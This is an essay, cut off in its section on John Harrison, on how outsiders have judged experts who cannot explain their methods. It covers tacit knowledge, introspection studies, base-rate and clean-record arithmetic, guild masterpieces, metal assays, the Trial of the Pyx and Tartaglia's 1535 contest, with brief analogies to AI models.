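# How Societies Checked Experts Who Could Not Explain Their Methods

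## Skill without explanation, and the ways to check it

Tacit knowledge is skill or knowledge that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. It is common in crafts, medicine, sport and the judging of art, so employers, buyers, patients and courts often have to decide whether to rely on someone who cannot explain their reasoning. Institutions have tried many ways of deciding over the centuries, with mixed success. Users of AI systems now face a similar problem, because a model can do difficult work well while nobody, including its developers, can explain in much detail how.

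Catching a ball is a simple example of skill without explanation. When people run to catch a ball that is coming straight towards them, they adjust their speed so that their angle of gaze, measured up from the horizontal, keeps rising but at a decreasing rate. If the angle starts to fall, the ball will drop in front of them and they need to move forward faster. If the rise speeds up, the ball will go over their heads. If we ignore air resistance and assume the ball leaves the thrower at the catcher's eye level, the tangent of the gaze angle for a catcher standing where the ball will come down is *gt*/2*v*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *t* the time since the throw and *v* the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) calls this method the gaze heuristic and contrasts it with the idea that players unconsciously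 calculate the trajectory.

People who are good at catching a ball do not know that they use the angle of their gaze to judge where to run. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people, all of whom thought themselves above average at ball games, how they could tell whether to run forwards or back. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics graduate student who was working the answer out from first principles and still got the use of the angle wrong. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they watched for the top of the ball's flight, which cannot be right, because a catcher facing an approaching ball cannot see when it peaks, and fielders set off in the correct direction before it does. In a later experiment, nine students caught balls while paying attention to their gaze, and after each throw chose from seven descriptions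 of what their gaze had just done. For the catch closest to eye level, only one student chose correctly. The better players were more confident in their answers but no more accurate, though nine is a small group.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers discuss such cases using a distinction that Ryle (1945) drew in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. Knowing that means knowing a fact, and knowing how means being able to do something well. Ryle argued against the view that intelligent action is guided by facts or rules the agent has first considered. His example was a chess player who teaches a weak opponent every maxim in the game. The opponent can memorise and recite them all and still play badly, because knowing a maxim is different from seeing that it applies now. A further rule about when to apply the maxim does not help, since the opponent must apply that rule intelligently too,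 and so on without end. At some point there has to be an ability that does not consist in consulting a rule.

Ryle did not think this made skill mysterious, because someone can in principle always explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, even if the skilled person cannot. The physics of catching is one such explanation. On Ryle's account, a person might know the principles of cookery well enough to teach them and still cook badly, while a clever cook might never have considered a principle. An oral examination on those principles would therefore pass the bad cook and fail the good one.

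Philosophers still dispute Ryle's conclusion. Snowdon (2003) sided with Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of the recent debate misreads Ryle. The practical problem is the same whoever is right, because a fact that an expert cannot state helps an examiner no more than an ability does.

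The word "tacit", in this sense, comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who is best known for the line "we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension*. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) applied the idea to recognising things as well as doing them. Cyclists may have no idea, or a quite mistaken one, of how they keep a bicycle upright. Doctors learn to recognise a disease at the bedside, and taxonomists learn to recognise an insect species, through years of practice that no textbook can replace. Recognising faces is an everyday example. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

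Polanyi argued that a skilled person attends to the whole and relies on the parts without attending to them. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball spoils the stroke. If Polanyi was right, asking experts to describe their work as they do it may make the work worse, and it is better for an observer to study the parts afterwards, as motion studies do.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of expert judgement cannot be put into words. They gathered 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or readers voted for a joke. They then compared the predictions of models trained on the full texts with those of models that saw only scores on criteria someone could write down. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics,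 law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the remainder but stop short of calling it tacit knowledge. They studied only texts, so the figures may be a poor guide to physical or sensory skills such as surgery or tasting.

### Silence, secrecy and sincere error

An expert who does not explain a method may be unable or unwilling to, and the two look alike from outside. The research blog Nintil separates them by whether the expert could pass on the knowledge by choosing to speak. A laboratory supplier could disclose prices covered by a confidentiality agreement, but a cook could not put into words the feel for when a quiche is done. The distinction matters because money or a court order can extract a secret, but not an explanation the expert does not have.

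Even willing experts with good records sometimes leave out an essential detail. Manufacturers of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, had to restart production decades after it had stopped. They had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project. Nintil recounts that the restart still took years and millions of dollars, because the process depended on an impurity that nobody on the first team had known was important.

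An expert may also give an explanation that is sincere, fluent and false. The classic evidence comes from experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality, and then said why. The 52 participants preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, and a larger study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also showed a bias to the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the experimenters asked about it directly.

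Other experiments in the paper show people overlooking real influences on their behaviour and reporting influences that had no detectable effect. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%, yet the students explained their choices by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. In another study, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, some of them without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons pick a cause that seems plausible, as an onlooker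 would, instead of observing their own thinking, and that they are right when the real cause is also a plausible one.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the position of a stocking causes the decision process but is not part of it, so missing it is not a failure of introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) also found experimental evidence against that conclusion in five studies with 1,144 people, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In the main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how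 much weight each attribute had carried. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants also did better than observers who had seen all their choices and earned money for accuracy, which suggests that participants were doing more than guessing from their own behaviour. They reported less accurately how they had combined the attributes.

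So people's accounts of their own choices are often accurate when the factors that influenced them were in plain view and were the kind that count as reasons. But a true account and a false one can sound the same, which is a problem for anyone checking an expert. Both research teams could tell true accounts from false ones only because they had varied the options themselves and could see from the choices what had mattered. The same problem affects AI models' accounts of their own reasoning.

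### What an outsider can check

An outsider who lacks the skill can check an expert in roughly six ways. An outcome check tests the finished work or its results, regardless of how the expert produced them. A process check examines how the expert works, by watching, reading records or asking for reasons. The findings above count against relying on the reasons, and Fogbank shows that even a faithful record of the steps can miss what made them succeed. Peer judgement relies on people who share the skill and may recognise good work without being able to define it. Agreement among peers shows that their judgements are consistent, but they may all be making the same mistakes.

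A credential shows that the expert once passed somebody else's check, so it can be no more reliable than that check, and it becomes less reliable over time. A track record consists of outcomes from real work. It has to include failures, which experts rarely volunteer. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Nintil quotes, proposed that laboratories publish the number of attempts behind a difficult measurement. An entry might list 165 runs over 17 months for the first success and about seven runs for each new sample since. Liability makes the expert pay when the work fails. This doesn't require anyone to understand the work, but the failure has to come to light, the injured party has to trace it to the expert, and the expert has to have something left to pay with.

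Most of these checks depend on outcomes, and some outcomes are hard for a buyer to see. Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Subwiki's *Search good* credits a 1970 paper by Phillip Nelson with distinguishing search goods from experience goods. A buyer can judge a search good before paying, as with the colour of a cloth, but can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use, or only at great expense. *Advertising and information* (Ekelund, Mixon and Ressler, 1995) later applied the category to Yellow Pages advertisements in six US cities.

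Much expert work is a credence good, meaning that customers cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. A patient who has had an appendix removed may recover in the same way whether the organ was diseased or healthy, so the recovery does not show whether the surgeon's judgement was sound. A pathologist can often tell by examining the appendix under a microscope. An inspector may therefore be able to judge work that the customer cannot, provided somebody pays for the inspection and the expert does not control it.

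### Two pieces of arithmetic

Suppose a bank asks an examiner to check 10,000 cheques for forged signatures, and 10 are forged. The base rate, meaning the share of forgeries among the cases examined, is 1 in 1,000. The examiner catches nine of the ten forgeries. The examiner's false positive rate, the share of genuine signatures wrongly called forged, is 2%. With 9,990 genuine cheques, even this low rate produces about 200 false alarms. The examiner therefore flags about 209 cheques, of which nine, or about 4%, are forged.

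In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of forgeries caught and *f* the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged item really is a forgery is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the same examiner checks a test batch in which half the cheques are forged, 98% of the flags will be correct, even though the examiner's skill hasn't changed. Overall accuracy is no better a guide to skill. On the original 10,000 cheques, this examiner is right 98% of the time, while a colleague who called every signature genuine without looking would be right 99.9% of the time.

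The other calculation concerns clean records. Let an expert have an unknown failure rate *p* and pass *n* independent trials without a failure. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. After 100 trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, because an expert who failed more often than that would get through all 100 without a failure less than one time in twenty. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failure. A single failure among the *n* raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*. The approximation is inaccurate for very small *n*, and the exact formula shows that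 one flawless test piece rules out only failure rates above 95%. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the expert fails as often at work as under test, but a candidate who knows which trials count may take more care over them.

### Four questions

These considerations give four questions to put to any expert and any test.

1. Is there a ground truth, a right answer known independently of the expert? A hatchery can let its birds grow up and see how many a chick sexer sorted correctly. Nothing comparable settles which of two short stories is better, and a test there can measure only how far judges agree.

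2. Does the ground truth arrive soon enough? A weather forecaster learns the answer the next day. The designer of a dam may have retired before a fault appears, and by then the client has long since had to decide whom to trust.

3. Do the tested cases resemble the real work? The batch of half-forged cheques did not, and it made a 4% hit rate look like 98%.

4. Can the expert profit by gaming the test, that is, by improving the measured result without improving the work? Written criteria are an obvious target, and leaning on them has a cost even when nobody cheats. Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight their models gave to the criteria people could articulate, the more they lost of the preferences people could not.

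## Guild masterpieces and metal assays, 1150 to 1800

A craft guild was an association of the masters in one trade, usually in one town, and in most places only its members could legally practise that trade. From the Middle Ages until governments abolished them, guilds across much of Europe decided who could open a workshop. Much of a craftsman's skill was hard to put into words, so guilds judged candidates mainly by their years of service and a test piece. In the same centuries, goldsmiths and mints tested precious metal by methods that did not depend on who had made the object. Historians still disagree about whether the guilds' checks worked, but it is clearer what the metal tests could and could not detect.

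### From apprentice to master

Training usually began with an indenture, a contract that bound a young person to a master for a fixed number of years. The master taught the trade and often provided board and lodging, and in return the apprentice worked for less than the market wage. An English statute of 1563 set the term at seven years, which was already the custom in London. In *Transferring useful knowledge*, Prak and Wallis estimate that as many as a quarter of European boys, and quite a few girls, trained this way.

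Neither the contracts nor the guilds specified what an apprentice had to learn. Some contracts required only that the master share the secrets of the trade. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, attributes this to the nature of the skill, since nobody could judge an apprentice's proficiency until after the training. Prak and Wallis think guilds more likely saw their main job as properly recording the training. Either way, a completed term showed that someone had spent years in a workshop, but not what they had learned there.

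A trained apprentice became a journeyman, who worked for wages in other people's workshops. Some guilds, notably in Germany and Austria, made journeymen travel for several years before applying to become masters. Employers could not know how a newcomer to their town had trained, and in the late Middle Ages certificates of apprenticeship became common. Epstein suggests that growing labour mobility may also explain the spread of masterpieces. But many craftsmen never went through all these stages. Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* draws on 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies and reports that 60% of Italian guilds had no training requirements.

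In guilds that required a masterpiece, it was the last test a candidate had to pass. In 1497 the Antwerp cabinetmakers introduced one that consisted of two different cabinets and a table. The dean of the guild decided whether the table should be round or square. Caen, De Munck and De Laet, in *Technical Prescriptions and Regulations for Craftsmen in the Southern Netherlands*, think the choice probably depended on what the candidate's workshop usually made.

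In 1700, glaziers in the Flemish town of Aalst had to make the coat of arms of the Guild of St Luke, which meant cutting three small shields out of a larger piece of glass without breaking the glass around them. One slip would ruin the piece, and an examiner needed little judgement to see whether it was intact. Glaziers also used the technique in actual windows, and two stained-glass windows made in Bruges around 1490 contain several examples.

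In Brussels in 1752, the glaziers' test had three stages, each assessed separately. The candidate first drew the guild's usual model, 2.5 square feet in area, from a pattern the guild kept. A masterpiece by Jean-François Bosmans, made in about 1790, survives in Leuven, and its lead pattern also appears in a Bruges pattern book from the early eighteenth century. If the designs changed that little, candidates could practise the test piece long before the examination.

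Some tests also became narrower. In Ghent in 1600, the guild could ask for a glass lantern, an oval stained-glass roundel or a leaded panel, which roughly matched the three branches of the trade. In 1784 the guild in Mechelen apparently wanted only a window two feet square with the right lead pattern. Demand for stained glass had fallen by then, which explains part of the change. Caen and colleagues also see a shift across the crafts towards testing only basic skills, as products became more complex and workshops more specialised. Customers could then learn less from a pass about the specialised work the new master would do.

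The guild's masters controlled the examination, so a candidate's judges were also future competitors. They also had reasons to be lenient with some candidates. Masters' close relatives paid low entry fees or none almost everywhere. According to Ogilvie's *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, guilds also certified members' sons indiscriminately and admitted other journeymen as masters without seriously testing their skills. A master's widow could often run the workshop without any guild training. In the records Ogilvie collected, widows headed 8% of guild workshops between 1354 and 1861.

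Guild officers could still inspect a craftsman's work after he became a master. They searched workshops and put seals on goods that met the standard. Epstein argues that searches were fairly rare. In seventeenth-century London, a city approaching half a million people, the Coopers' Company visited no more than 30 workplaces every three months. Officials in large cities kept to set dates and routes, which gave careless masters time to tidy up. Craftsmen also worried about losing trade secrets to inspectors who were their rivals, and the searchers of the London wire-drawers agreed to keep such inspectors out of one member's workroom. Searchers who did get in could find departures from the rules only by looking at the finished product, so the searches were largely checks on outcomes, even though on paper they were checks on process.

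### Antwerp writes its rules down

Antwerp's guilds added these formal requirements quite late. De Munck (2011), in *Guilds, Product Quality and Intrinsic Value*, finds that until the fifteenth century they could decide on new members case by case. Most introduced a fixed term of apprenticeship between about 1450 and 1550. Standard masterpieces appeared between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries. The city roughly quadrupled in size between the late 1400s and 1550–75, and masters could no longer rely on knowing one another. Meanwhile, entrepreneurs with no craft training were hiring their own apprentices and journeymen.

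De Munck believes the new rules were meant to shut these entrepreneurs out. *Gilding golden ages* (De Munck 2011) concludes that standard requirements arose from social and rent-seeking concerns (rent-seeking is the use of legal privilege to earn more than open competition would allow). The rules may also have stopped bad producers from driving out good ones. A test can serve both purposes, so the motive of the people who introduced it does not show whether it measured skill.

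The Antwerp diamond cutters show how little a guild could put into writing. When they asked the city for permission to form a guild in 1582, they contrasted outsiders, who made inferior goods, with insiders who had practised the art since childhood. The new guild's rules required stones to be "well and carefully cut" but did not define the phrase. The board assumed people in the trade knew what it meant. De Munck points out that the meaning was partly a matter of convention, since somebody had to decide whether a tint in the stone was a flaw or an attraction, and whether the cut had to be perfectly symmetrical. Only someone who already shared the cutters' taste could apply the rule, so a customer from outside the trade could not have used it to check a stone.

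### The case for the guilds

Epstein's defence of guilds is mainly about training. Adam Smith had argued in the eighteenth century that most crafts took far less than seven years to learn, so long apprenticeships must really have been meant to keep competitors out. Epstein replies that Smith treated tacit skills as if masters could pass them on at almost no cost. A master had to spend time on a beginner and put up with spoiled materials, and he recovered the cost later, when the apprentice had become useful but was still working for less than the market wage.

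This arrangement gives both sides a reason to cheat. A half-trained apprentice can leave for better pay, which a rival master can offer because he has no training costs to recover. If masters expect this, they will train fewer people. Masters can cheat by using apprentices as cheap labour and teaching them very little, or by dismissing them early. On Epstein's account, guilds existed largely to enforce the bargain. They punished poaching with penalties and boycotts, and they found new masters for apprentices whose first master had died. On this view, a long term was partly a repayment period, so its length was a poor guide to the difficulty of the craft.

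Epstein also doubts that guilds were strong enough to be the monopolies their critics describe. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. *Access to the Trade* (Prak, Crowston and colleagues, 2018) supports part of his argument. Using data on over 100,000 masters, mostly from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, it found that guilds in most towns admitted large numbers of immigrants and people with no family in the guild. This weakens the claim that guilds were closed to outsiders, though an open guild could still judge skill poorly.

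The argument about quality is that guilds helped distant buyers, who could not easily tell good cloth from bad. According to Ogilvie, Epstein argued in 2008 that guilds enforced minimum standards, which reduced variation in quality, and that urban guilds making luxury goods could protect their brand names. A buyer who trusted the guild's mark would not need to know the weaver. In a 1998 article, however, Epstein treated quality control as a secondary function of guilds and accepted that city authorities or merchants could provide it just as well, as they did in late medieval Douai and Milan.

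### Fines, merchants and untrained widows

Ogilvie objects that many claims about quality rest on guild legislation, which shows what guilds promised rather than what they did. Her main evidence is the account books of the largest guild of worsted weavers in the Black Forest region of Württemberg, from the late sixteenth to the late eighteenth century. Worsted is a cloth made from combed wool. The guild issued many fines for poor quality, but they were lower than its fines for any other kind of offence.

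Epstein read the large number of fines as a sign that the guild took quality seriously. Ogilvie answers that offences were common because the penalties were too small to deter anyone. She argues that a guild that cared about quality would have raised the fines rather than tolerate frequent violations for two centuries. The number of fines alone cannot settle the matter, because it depends both on how much bad cloth the weavers made and on how hard the inspectors looked for it. A strict guild with honest weavers and a lazy guild with careless ones could both record few fines. The low fines support Ogilvie's argument, but they are evidence about deterrence and provide little direct evidence about the quality of the cloth.

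The merchants' behaviour is better evidence. Weavers, merchants, officials and even guild inspectors called the guild's controls inadequate, and merchants soon began to inspect cloth themselves when they bought it. They had money at stake and handled cloth every day, so they were well placed to judge how reliable the guild's approval was. Ogilvie thinks guild inspectors had little reason to learn to detect more than superficial faults, such as the wrong size, which merchants could see anyway. Inspectors were also reluctant to punish fellow members.

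Inspectors could also be strict for the wrong reasons. In 1661 the weaver Jacob Zeyher complained that his guild would not seal his cloths, which meant he could not sell them. The guild called them terrible and very cheap, and said they were greatly harming the craft. Zeyher said that customers in Offenburg wanted cloth of that width. Epstein interpreted the case as an attempt by Zeyher to use the guild's trademark improperly, but Ogilvie replies that the guild's complaint does not mention this. She also admits that nobody can now tell whether the cloth was bad or merely an unusual width. Guilds that refused a seal might be protecting buyers from poor work or other weavers from a cheaper rival.

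Ogilvie also compared twelve European worsted industries. Guild inspection failed in four, including those of York and Valenciennes, while the other eight, which had weak guilds or none, achieved suitable quality by other means. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, buyers checked cheap cloth at the point of sale, and the region became the most successful worsted producer in eighteenth-century Europe. The comparison shows that guilds were not necessary for quality control in worsted. It is weaker evidence that guilds made quality worse, because the regions differed in many other ways and worsted may have been easier for a buyer to judge than a lock or a watch.

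Dropout rates are harder to interpret. Ogilvie reports that a third to a half of guild apprentices left before finishing, and Prak and Wallis put the figure at more than half for seventeenth-century England. This is a problem for Epstein's view that guilds existed to hold apprentices to their contracts, because they often failed to do so. But it is weak evidence about the competence of masters, since almost everyone in England who joined a guild and opened a workshop had completed the term. Many who left had served three or four years and must have learned something useful.

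The closest thing to a test of certification is probably the work of people who skipped it. Masters' widows with no guild training, some of whom had been married only briefly, made goods that passed both guild and merchant inspection and sold in export markets. Ogilvie adds that guilds fought illegal producers because customers could not tell their goods from the guild's own. If formal training had been essential, these products should have been visibly worse. The comparison is limited because widows could have learned the work informally at home, and unlicensed workers who made bad goods may have gone out of business without leaving a record.

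### What nobody has measured

To find out whether masterpieces predicted good work, a historian would need the results of many examinations, including the failures, and records of what the same people produced afterwards. Records of similar craftsmen who never took the test would also help. Neither Epstein nor Ogilvie compares examination results with later work in this way. Surviving masterpieces cannot replace that comparison, because most of them passed, and failed candidates who were barred from opening a workshop left no later work as masters to examine.

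Prak and Wallis show that historians can at least link some craftsmen to their work. They identified 113 London silversmiths from makers' marks on objects that survive in collections or have come up at auction, and looked up their apprentices in guild records. Silversmiths with one surviving piece had trained an average of three apprentices, compared with five for those with two to four pieces and seven for those with five or more. Families may have sought out the best masters, which would mean that reputation partly served as certification. But a large workshop also makes more objects and needs more apprentices, so the pattern could partly reflect size. Prak and Wallis acknowledge that their evidence doesn't directly measure the quality of the training.

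Even an honest masterpiece was a sample of one. A single flawless piece rules out only very high failure rates, and the candidate knew which piece would count. It could show that someone was capable of good work under examination, but not how often they would do it in everyday work. Without records linking the test to later performance, there is no good reason to count the masterpiece as a check that worked.

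### Testing the metal instead of the maker

De Munck finds that guild marks typically guaranteed raw materials, such as the purity of silver, the amount of lead in tinware or the origin of a fibre, rather than skill. Guilds could never be sure that their members were more skilled than outsiders, and towns sometimes preferred immigrants who knew newer techniques. A metal's composition was easier to guarantee because anyone with the right equipment could test it.

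The quickest method used a touchstone, a dark, fine-grained stone. The tester rubbed the object on it to leave a streak of metal, then compared the colour with streaks from needles of known purity. Acid made the comparison sharper because it attacks impure gold more than pure gold. The test did very little damage to the object, but it depended on the tester's eye and sampled only the surface, so an object with a thick layer of good gold over a cheaper core could pass.

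Fire assay was slower and more exact. To test silver, the assayer scraped off a small sample, weighed it, wrapped it in lead and heated it in a porous cup made of bone ash. The lead and the base metals oxidised and soaked into the cup, leaving a bead of silver. If a 500-milligram sample left a bead of 462.5 milligrams, the metal was 92.5% silver, the sterling standard. Gold needed an extra step, in which nitric acid dissolved any silver in the bead. The assayer needed considerable skill, but another assayer could check the result by testing a fresh sample, whereas no equivalent test could settle whether a diamond was well cut.

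A hallmark recorded the result of an assay on the object. An English law of 1300 required the wardens of the goldsmiths' craft to test silver vessels and mark those that passed with a leopard's head. From 1478, London marks included a letter that changed each year, so people could trace who had been responsible for the assay. Buyers of a marked cup knew what its metal was worth, but the mark did not cover its design or workmanship.

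Testers could have a financial interest in the result even when the test was objective. Ogilvie cites a study of the London pewterers' company, which fined provincial workshops on flimsy grounds because it shared the proceeds of fines and seized metal with the Crown. The company could profit from finding faults even if they did not matter to customers.

### The Trial of the Pyx

The most elaborate test of this kind was for coins. The London mint made money from metal supplied by the king, barons and merchants, who all wanted to be sure they got back what they were owed. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, traces the solution, the Trial of the Pyx, to as early as 1150. The pyx was a box that held sample coins until the trial. The judges were largely independent of the mint. Encyclopedia of Money's *Trial of the Pyx (England)* (2015) describes a jury of 12 citizens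 and 12 members of the Goldsmiths' Company, who compared the coins with the official standard.

The trial used samples because there were too many coins to weigh individually and because assaying a coin destroyed it. In a description from 1280, the master of the mint and an official called the changer mix the coins thoroughly on a table. The changer then had to "take a handful in the middle of the heap", working round it nine or ten times until he had six pounds. The suspicious parties had come close to random sampling before anyone had a theory of it. The sample also came from ordinary production, which made it a fairer test than a masterpiece.

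The procedure later became more regular. In Isaac Newton's time at the mint, from 1696 to 1727, the staff set aside one coin for every 15 pounds of gold or 60 pounds of silver, according to Kean's *How To Be Smarter Than Isaac Newton*. For guineas, the main gold coin, that was roughly one in 675. But the people being tested now set aside the sample themselves, so its randomness depended on their honesty.

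Coins could not all weigh exactly the same, so the mint's contract allowed a margin of error, known as the remedy. Newton's coins passed the trial in August 1716. Newton and the Mint's *Result of pyx trial held 29 August 1716* gives the remedy for gold as 40 grains per pound, covering errors in weight and purity together. A pound contained 5,760 grains, so the remedy was about 0.7%.

One master of the mint went to prison for six weeks in 1318 after a bad result, according to the Numismatic Bibliomania Society. In 1710 the jury decided that Newton's coins contained too little gold, according to History Hit's *The Royal Mint*. Newton replied that the jury's trial plate, the piece of metal used as a reference for the coins, was purer than the law required. If he was right, the jury had failed good coins because its reference metal was wrong.

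### The square-root mistake

The jury weighed coins in bulk, perhaps 100 at a time, which sensibly replaced 100 small weighing errors with one. But officials miscalculated the allowance for the batch. They multiplied the remedy, the permitted error for one coin, by the number of coins, which would be right only if every coin were wrong in the same direction. In an honest batch some coins are heavy and others light, and the errors mostly cancel out.

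If the errors in individual coins are independent and each has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of *σ*, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. The total error for *n* coins then has a variance of *nσ*² and a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*, so the allowance should grow with the square root of the number of coins. Abraham de Moivre found this rule in about 1730, nearly six centuries after the trials began.

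*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer 2007) illustrates the problem with a guinea weighing 128 grains and a tolerance of 1/400, or 0.32 grains per coin. (Wainer prints 0.28, apparently a slip.) The allowances then compare as follows.

| Coins weighed together | Allowance under the old rule (grains) | Allowance under the square-root rule (grains) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 32 | 3.2 |
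| 10,000 | 3,200 | 32 |

The newsletter Entropic Thoughts puts the limit for a single coin at about two standard deviations, which would make *σ* 0.16 grains here. A batch of 100 honestly made coins then has a standard deviation of 1.6 grains, and the old rule allowed an error 20 times as large. A dishonest master could therefore make guineas 0.27 grains too light on average. A batch of 100 would be about 27 grains short, within the limit of 32, and would fail only about once in a thousand trials. Under the square-root rule, it would almost certainly fail. On 100,000 guineas, the master would save enough gold to make about 210 more.

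Weighing the coins separately would also have exposed this fraud. About 38% of the shaved coins would have fallen below the limit for a single coin, compared with about 2% of honest ones. The jury's allowance per coin was reasonable for a coin weighed alone but far too generous for 100 weighed together.

It is less clear how often anyone took advantage of this. Stigler says limited evidence suggests that masters gradually learned to make coins slightly light. In draft notes (Newton and the Mint, *Query regarding the master's liability for pyx trial results*), Newton explained that it was not practical to coin silver exactly, so the master could err within limits but had to account to the king for any excess or shortfall. That rule should have reduced the temptation by taking away the profit from light coins, provided the king's officials could work out how much metal was missing. However,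 Newton was master himself and had every reason to describe the post as one without opportunities for theft.

The trial was good at detecting large frauds but poor at detecting small, steady ones. By Wainer's figures, it would have caught a master who kept back much more than 1/400 of the gold, and the assay separately limited how far anyone could dilute the metal. Kean therefore goes too far in calling the trial a sham that was worse than worthless.

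Bulk weighing was also poor at detecting uneven coins because it showed only the average, so a batch with many heavy coins and many light ones could pass easily. Merchants could then pick out the heavy coins, melt them down and have the metal minted into a larger number of new coins. Wainer points out that someone inside the mint could do the same and keep the surplus gold. To find uneven coins, an inspector had to examine coins individually, as an official inquiry did in 1848. HistData's *Trial of the Pyx* preserves the results for 10,000 gold sovereigns, sorted by how far each one departed from the standard.

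## Secret methods judged by results, 1535 to 1775

Assayers could test a coin without knowing how the mint had made it. People who paid for secret methods also had to judge the results without knowing how they were produced, because an inventor who explained a method too early might get nothing for it. Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in sixteenth-century Venice, and John Harrison, an eighteenth-century English clockmaker, could each explain at least part of their methods, but they kept the explanations secret and asked others to judge the results. Anyone who could multiply could check Tartaglia's answers. Harrison's watch was harder to check because the tests required ships and astronomers, and the process involved more than a decade of argument.

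### Thirty sealed problems

In Tartaglia's time a mathematician could win pupils, a higher salary or a university chair by beating a rival in a public contest, so a new method was often worth more as a secret. According to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, each contestant set the other a list of problems, and whoever solved more by the deadline won. By convention, contestants set only problems they could solve themselves. On 22 February 1535, Tartaglia and his challenger, Antonio Maria Fior, each left thirty problems with a Venetian notary. They had forty or fifty days to solve them, and the loser would owe a lavish dinner for each problem he left unsolved.

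Fior had a secret rule from an older mathematician, Scipione del Ferro, and De Angelis thinks Fior hoped it would bring him a job or fame. The rule solved one type of cubic equation (an equation that contains the cube of the unknown), and all thirty of Fior's problems were of that type. In his own account, reprinted in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, Tartaglia says he discovered the same rule only eight days before the notary was due to collect the problems. He solved all thirty in two hours, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

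Fior's seventeenth problem was about a tree 12 braccia high (the braccio was an Italian unit of length). The tree breaks so that the height left standing is the cube root of the length that falls. If the standing part is *x*, the fallen part is *x*³, and so

*x*³ + *x* = 12.

Suppose someone gives the answer as 2.144. You can check it by cubing 2.144, which gives 9.855, and adding 2.144. The total is 11.999, which is 12 apart from rounding. No other height works, because *x*³ + *x* increases whenever *x* does.

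Finding the exact answer is harder. In modern notation, the trick is to write *x* as the difference of two numbers, *u* − *v*. Cubing this and rearranging gives

*x*³ + 3*uvx* = *u*³ − *v*³.

This matches Fior's equation if 3*uv* = 1 and *u*³ − *v*³ = 12. So *u*³ and *v*³ differ by 12 and multiply to 1/27, and anyone who can solve a quadratic equation can find them. They are √(36 + 1/27) + 6 and √(36 + 1/27) − 6, or about 12.0031 and 0.0031. Their cube roots are about 2.2896 and 0.1456, and the difference between these, 2.1440, solves Fior's equation. A judge who knew none of this could still confirm that the answer was right, much as a computer can check a proof it could not have found.

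Exact answers can also give the method away. The solution to the tree problem, written out in full with its square and cube roots, is practically the rule itself. When the physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano asked for the thirty problems with their solutions, Tartaglia sent only the problems, because he thought Cardano would work out the rule from a single solved case.

The contest is good evidence that Tartaglia could solve Fior's type of equation. One approximate answer would not prove this, since someone could reach 2.144 by trial and error, but thirty answers in two hours would be hard to produce without a general rule. The time is less certain than the result, because it rests largely on Tartaglia's word, and an acquaintance who asked him about it found it hard to believe.

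The contest was much weaker evidence about other equations. In 1539 Cardano persuaded Tartaglia to reveal the rule under an oath of secrecy, and soon got stuck on *x*³ = 9*x* + 10. Solving this equation by the rule requires the square root of 25 − 27, a negative number, even though the equation has an ordinary solution, 1 + √6, or about 3.45. The number under the square root is always positive in Fior's type of equation, so no number of problems like his would have exposed the difficulty. Tartaglia replied that Cardano was using the wrong method, and wrote a note to himself about misleading Cardano.

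### Half a degree, or two minutes

Unlike a correct solution to a cubic, a clock that is right today may be wrong next week. A navigator in mid-ocean also had no quick way to check the position a clock gave, and might discover a mistake only by running into land.

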